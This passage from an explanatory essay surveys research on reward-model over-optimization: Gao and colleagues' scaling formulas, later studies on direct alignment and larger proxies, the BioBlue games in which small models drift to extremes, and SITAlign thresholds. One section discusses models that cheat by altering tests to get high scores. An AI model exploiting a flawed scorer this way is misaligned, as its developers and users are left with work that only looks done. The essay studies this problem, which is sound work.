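The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2 (invented values), best-of-n sampling would work best with about 1,400 answers to choose from, but a developer would have to choose from about 200 billion to lose the whole gain. Picking from a model's own answers is therefore a fairly gentle kind of optimization. Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each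 training step starts where the last one ended.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well at values up to 60,000. The gold score declined less with larger proxies and with proxies trained on more comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalizing KL divergence did no better than stopping training early, though this may have depended on the settings.

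When they compared a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The more capable model didn't seem to find more of the proxy's mistakes. This is mildly reassuring, but they tried only two sizes and thought neither model was capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy. They warned that the curves might not hold for models that were.

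Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because well-behaved random noise in the proxies would only have slowed the rise. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy might keep rewarding length after it stopped helping. In other experiments, the researchers had seen optimized models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

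So a learned proxy can fail under optimization pressure much as the theory predicts, even when nobody has deliberately left anything out of it. In these experiments, the damage was worse answers to questions. Both formulas imply unlimited losses only when extended far beyond the data.

### Do newer models show the same pattern?

Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly to fit people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the decline still occurs with these methods, even though there is no reward model to exploit. GPT-4 judged the results in place of a gold model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted them with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d did about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact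 formula. Correcting for the length of answers didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

The most recent test uses much larger models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score reachable by using it to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers.

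This peak rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of M. The fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were exact, and about 95% to 96% when random noise reversed a third of them. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. On either curve, extra data raises the peak very slowly. Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model where the true scores of answers follow a bell curve:

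gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of the true scores, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit that the data impose by only about 37%. A developer gains nothing by allowing more divergence than the data can support.

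In the proof, optimizing too hard is wasteful but harmless, because the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true score given the data. An answer that nobody has compared with another gets the average score, so an AI has no reason to prefer it. Harm arises when a proxy gives high scores to answers unlike any in its training data, as real proxies evidently do. A proxy that treated its estimates for such answers as uncertain, and scored them accordingly, could therefore prevent much of the damage, even if the AI maximized it.

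The experiments show how high the score peaks, but not how far it drops afterwards. Aouad and colleagues also picked among existing answers, or reweighted them to approximate what reinforcement learning would produce, rather than training a language model against their proxies. Their results confirm that limited data still restricts useful optimization when the reward models are larger and newer, but they don't show how a frontier model would behave after months of reinforcement learning.

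### Keeping a quantity within a range

In these experiments, researchers applied the optimization from outside. A language model could also go to extremes through its own choices. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this by having Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini play four simple games. Each model played each game ten times, for 100 steps each time.

In the simplest game, the model has to keep a randomly drifting quantity near a target. Another game has two such quantities, each with its own target. In a third, the model divides up to 10 units per step between two growing totals, with diminishing returns and a penalty for letting the totals diverge. In the last, the model harvests a resource that grows back.

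The models received the rules, the full history of the game, and a separate score for each objective. Pihlakas and Kuriakose designed the games so that a model scored best by doing what they wanted, with no loophole to exploit.

Both models mostly succeeded with a single target. With two, they often let one quantity run far past its target, although the two were independent and playing the simple game twice would have been enough. In the game with growing totals, both models tended to put everything into one and abandon the other. A hint about the need for balance improved their play but didn't prevent the failures. These are some of the runs that Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose as illustrations:

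| Game | Model | State after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | One quantity 3 above its target, the other 10,978 above |
| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | One quantity 5 above its target, the other 227 above |
| Two totals | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Totals of 1,076 and 154 |
| Two totals, with hint | GPT-4o mini | Totals of 125 and 1,105 |
| Two totals, with hint | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Totals of 659 and 571 |

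The paper doesn't give failure rates, so we can't say what share of runs ended like the first one. Some runs went well for all 100 steps, and many went well for tens of steps before the model drifted. In the second run in the table, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets for about 40 steps. The drift often began long before the model ran out of room for the game's history.

A maximizer would have played these games well, because the penalties for overshooting were much larger than the rewards for consuming more. Near the end of the first run, GPT-4o mini was earning about 325 points a step for consumption and losing nearly 110,000 for overshooting. In the third run, Claude 3.5 Haiku's last 10 units earned it less than 1 point and brought a penalty of 460.

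Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations without claiming to know which is right. The models may have copied their own recent moves instead of following the instructions. Training may have taught them that more is usually better. They may have in effect added the objectives together, which can favour putting everything into one objective, as in the earlier example of an AI with linear returns. Or the long, repetitive game may have gradually disturbed their internal states.

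The details of the runs make copying look especially plausible. When GPT-4o mini's consumption began to run away for good, it chose 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 on successive steps, as one would continue a number series. In the harvesting game, the same model settled into a repeating cycle of taking 2, 3 and 4 units. The resource stayed at its maximum of 20, and under the game's rules the model could have taken 5 units every step without reducing the stock. Copying explains both this low harvest and the runaway consumption, while a drive to maximize explains only the runaway consumption.

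If that is right, these runs are poor evidence that language models are secretly maximizers. They still count against the hope that systems which don't maximize will stay moderate, because a habit can also take an AI far from its target. But both models were small and are now old, so we can learn little from the runs about how often current frontier models drift like this.

### Thresholds in a language model

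*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a more direct test of "good enough". Its method, SITAlign, steers a language model's choice of words as it writes, to maximize one reward, such as helpfulness, while requiring others, such as harmlessness, to reach a threshold. SITAlign is therefore only partly a satisficer in Simon's sense.

The researchers first checked whether a threshold made sense for harmlessness. They had a language model with 7 billion parameters answer questions from a safety dataset, scored the answers with a reward model on a scale from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 to judge whether each was harmless. GPT-4 judged about 90% of the answers scoring above −12 to be harmless. The researchers concluded that getting an answer above that threshold is often enough, without searching for the most harmless answer possible.

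They then compared SITAlign with a method that maximizes a weighted combination of the rewards. They set the threshold so that SITAlign's answers would match or beat an ordinary baseline model's on harmlessness half the time. SITAlign beat the weighted method on helpfulness by 22.3%, measured by how often GPT-4 rated an answer at least as highly as the baseline's. The weighted method did better on harmlessness. Raising the threshold made SITAlign less helpful and, beyond a certain point, hardly improved harmlessness.

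This shows that a threshold can be a practical alternative to exact weights. Somebody still had to choose the threshold, but they didn't have to decide how much helpfulness a little extra harmlessness was worth. GPT-4 still judged up to about one in ten of the answers above −12 to be harmful, so a threshold that was good enough for this experiment might be far too low for a question about poisons.

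SITAlign also applies its thresholds to expected scores, so in principle better answers could offset a small chance of a very bad one, as with Armstrong's satisficer. It still maximizes helpfulness, so flaws in that reward could push the AI to extremes as before. The most important question here is whether thresholds reduce over-optimization, which *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves for future research.

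### What does cheating tell us about an AI's goals?

Developers also use automatic scorers to train and test models on long tasks such as programming. A model that is supposed to write a working program might instead get a high score by altering the tests, much as the simulated robot put its hand between the ball and the camera. Gao and colleagues note that earlier researchers had documented many cases of AI systems exploiting their objectives, and that over-optimizing a reward model can be seen as a special case of this.

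A model that cheats may want high scores, and it might want them just as much if it controlled a power station, but the cheating doesn't establish either. The model might cheat because it has come to value the score itself, because training rewarded similar shortcuts, or because it misunderstood which methods were allowed. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies here, since many combinations of goals and ways of pursuing them would produce the same behaviour.

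Cheating is therefore direct evidence that the scorer gave credit for something its designers didn't want, but indirect evidence about the model's final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake. We would learn more about those goals by seeing whether the model sought high scores when it had no task to complete, or gave up other apparent goals to get them.

Cheating also has little to do with indeterminate values. The designers may not be able to define "solving the task" exactly, but a program that tampers with its own test doesn't solve the task on any reasonable definition, so even a larger set of acceptable outcomes wouldn't include cheating.

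### Learned faces and the perfect cat

Katja Grace draws a more hopeful conclusion from what machine learning can already do. A system trained on thousands of photographs learns imperfectly what a face looks like, but the faces it draws usually look very much like real ones, including details such as nostrils. She expects learned values to be similarly close to human ones.

This is a good reply to cases in which an AI's values leave out boredom entirely, since modern systems learn from examples and pick up many details that nobody thought to list. But a system that draws a face produces something similar to its training data. A maximizer would search for the image with the highest face score among all possible images, most of which look nothing like a photograph.

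One of Grace's readers proposed a test of whether this matters. Researchers already knew that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture could fool an image classifier. The reader suggested that such mistakes might be so rare that only someone trying to fool the system would find them, so an AI pursuing its own idea of the good might never run into them. The test was to search for the image that a classifier scores highest as a cat. If that image looked like a cat to us, then by analogy the future that scores highest on a learned idea of value might also look good to us.

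According to an article on visualizing what neural networks respond to, researchers who adjust an image purely to make a neuron respond tend to get noise and meaningless fine patterns, "a kind of neural network optical illusion". If a classifier's score for "cat" behaves the same way, the highest-scoring image would not show a cat.

Grace could therefore be right about the faces a system draws, while her critics are right about the images that score highest. A colour image 224 pixels square consists of about 150,000 numbers. Photographs make up a tiny share of the possible combinations, and the classifier learns almost nothing about the rest in training. A search that can change every number separately will end up among images unlike those the classifier was trained on. Similarly, how much an AI's learned values can be trusted depends on how freely the AI can search.

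However, classifiers are rather easy to fool. Another commenter thought the problem was that datasets of still images contain too little information. They argued that an AI would learn what a cat is more like people do if it could also touch and hear things and see what happened when it moved them. The commenter did not know what kind of data would help an AI learn values in the same way.

The same commenter thought that if an AI's learned values were frozen while it became more capable, things could well go badly. But an AI would presumably go on learning as it met new situations. Gao and colleagues offer some mathematical support for this. Suppose developers collect new comparisons and retrain the proxy, so that the optimization proceeds in k rounds of equal length. If the constants stay the same, the gold score after reinforcement learning becomes

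R(d) = d·(α − β·ln d + β·ln k)

The peak is four times as high with four rounds as with one, and the model can move four times as far before reaching it. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and they expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds. The prediction also requires a reliable source of new comparisons, which they had because the gold model could score any answer. People asked to compare two very strange futures might have no settled preference.

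### A slightly distorted assistant

Companies try to train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, so Carlsmith's AI with a slightly odd idea of honesty may be a better example than the paperclip maker.

Suppose an assistant's idea of honesty includes mentioning every relevant fact. It might add a long note about salt to a soup recipe, or mention the dead man's debts in a letter of condolence. These are real failures, but an ordinary user would notice them, and most of the time the assistant would behave much like one with the right idea of honesty. To do great harm, it would have to pursue its idea of honesty far more aggressively, for example by forcing people to publish their diaries.

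Carlsmith thinks the same is true of many somewhat similar values, such as pleasure and fulfilled preferences. He considers it an open question how extreme the optimization has to be before pursuing one such value requires different actions from pursuing another, and which differences in values lead to this.

The over-optimization experiments come closest to answering this question. In them, optimizing a model for a somewhat inaccurate proxy improved its answers through quite a lot of optimization before making them worse. This favours Carlsmith's suggestion, since a model optimized no further than the point where its answers are best is a better assistant than an unoptimized one. But the amount of optimization needed to reach that point depended on the proxy and the amount of data, so we can't apply it to an assistant's idea of honesty. The models in these experiments could also choose only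 among answers, while an AI that ran a government could choose among laws and police forces.

### Testing with more than one set of values

None of these studies tests what happens when values are indeterminate. The gold model gives every answer an exact score, the games have exact targets, and SITAlign's thresholds are exact numbers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out another source of over-optimization, the mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann's work as an example of how philosophically difficult that mismatch can be.

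An experiment could come closer by using several gold models, each standing for one precisification, that agreed about ordinary answers but disagreed about unusual ones. Researchers could optimize a language model against one of them and score its answers on the rest. They could then count how many answers were good enough on at least one gold model and how many on all of them.

Suppose two gold models' scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.8. Picking the best of 1,000 answers by one model's score would raise that score by about 3.2 standard deviations and the other model's by about 2.6. If the correlation held under stronger selection, an AI that followed either model would score well on both, and it would matter little that there was no fact about which was right. But if the correlation broke down among the highest-scoring answers, the other model's score would eventually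 level off or fall, just as the gold score falls when researchers optimize a proxy too far.
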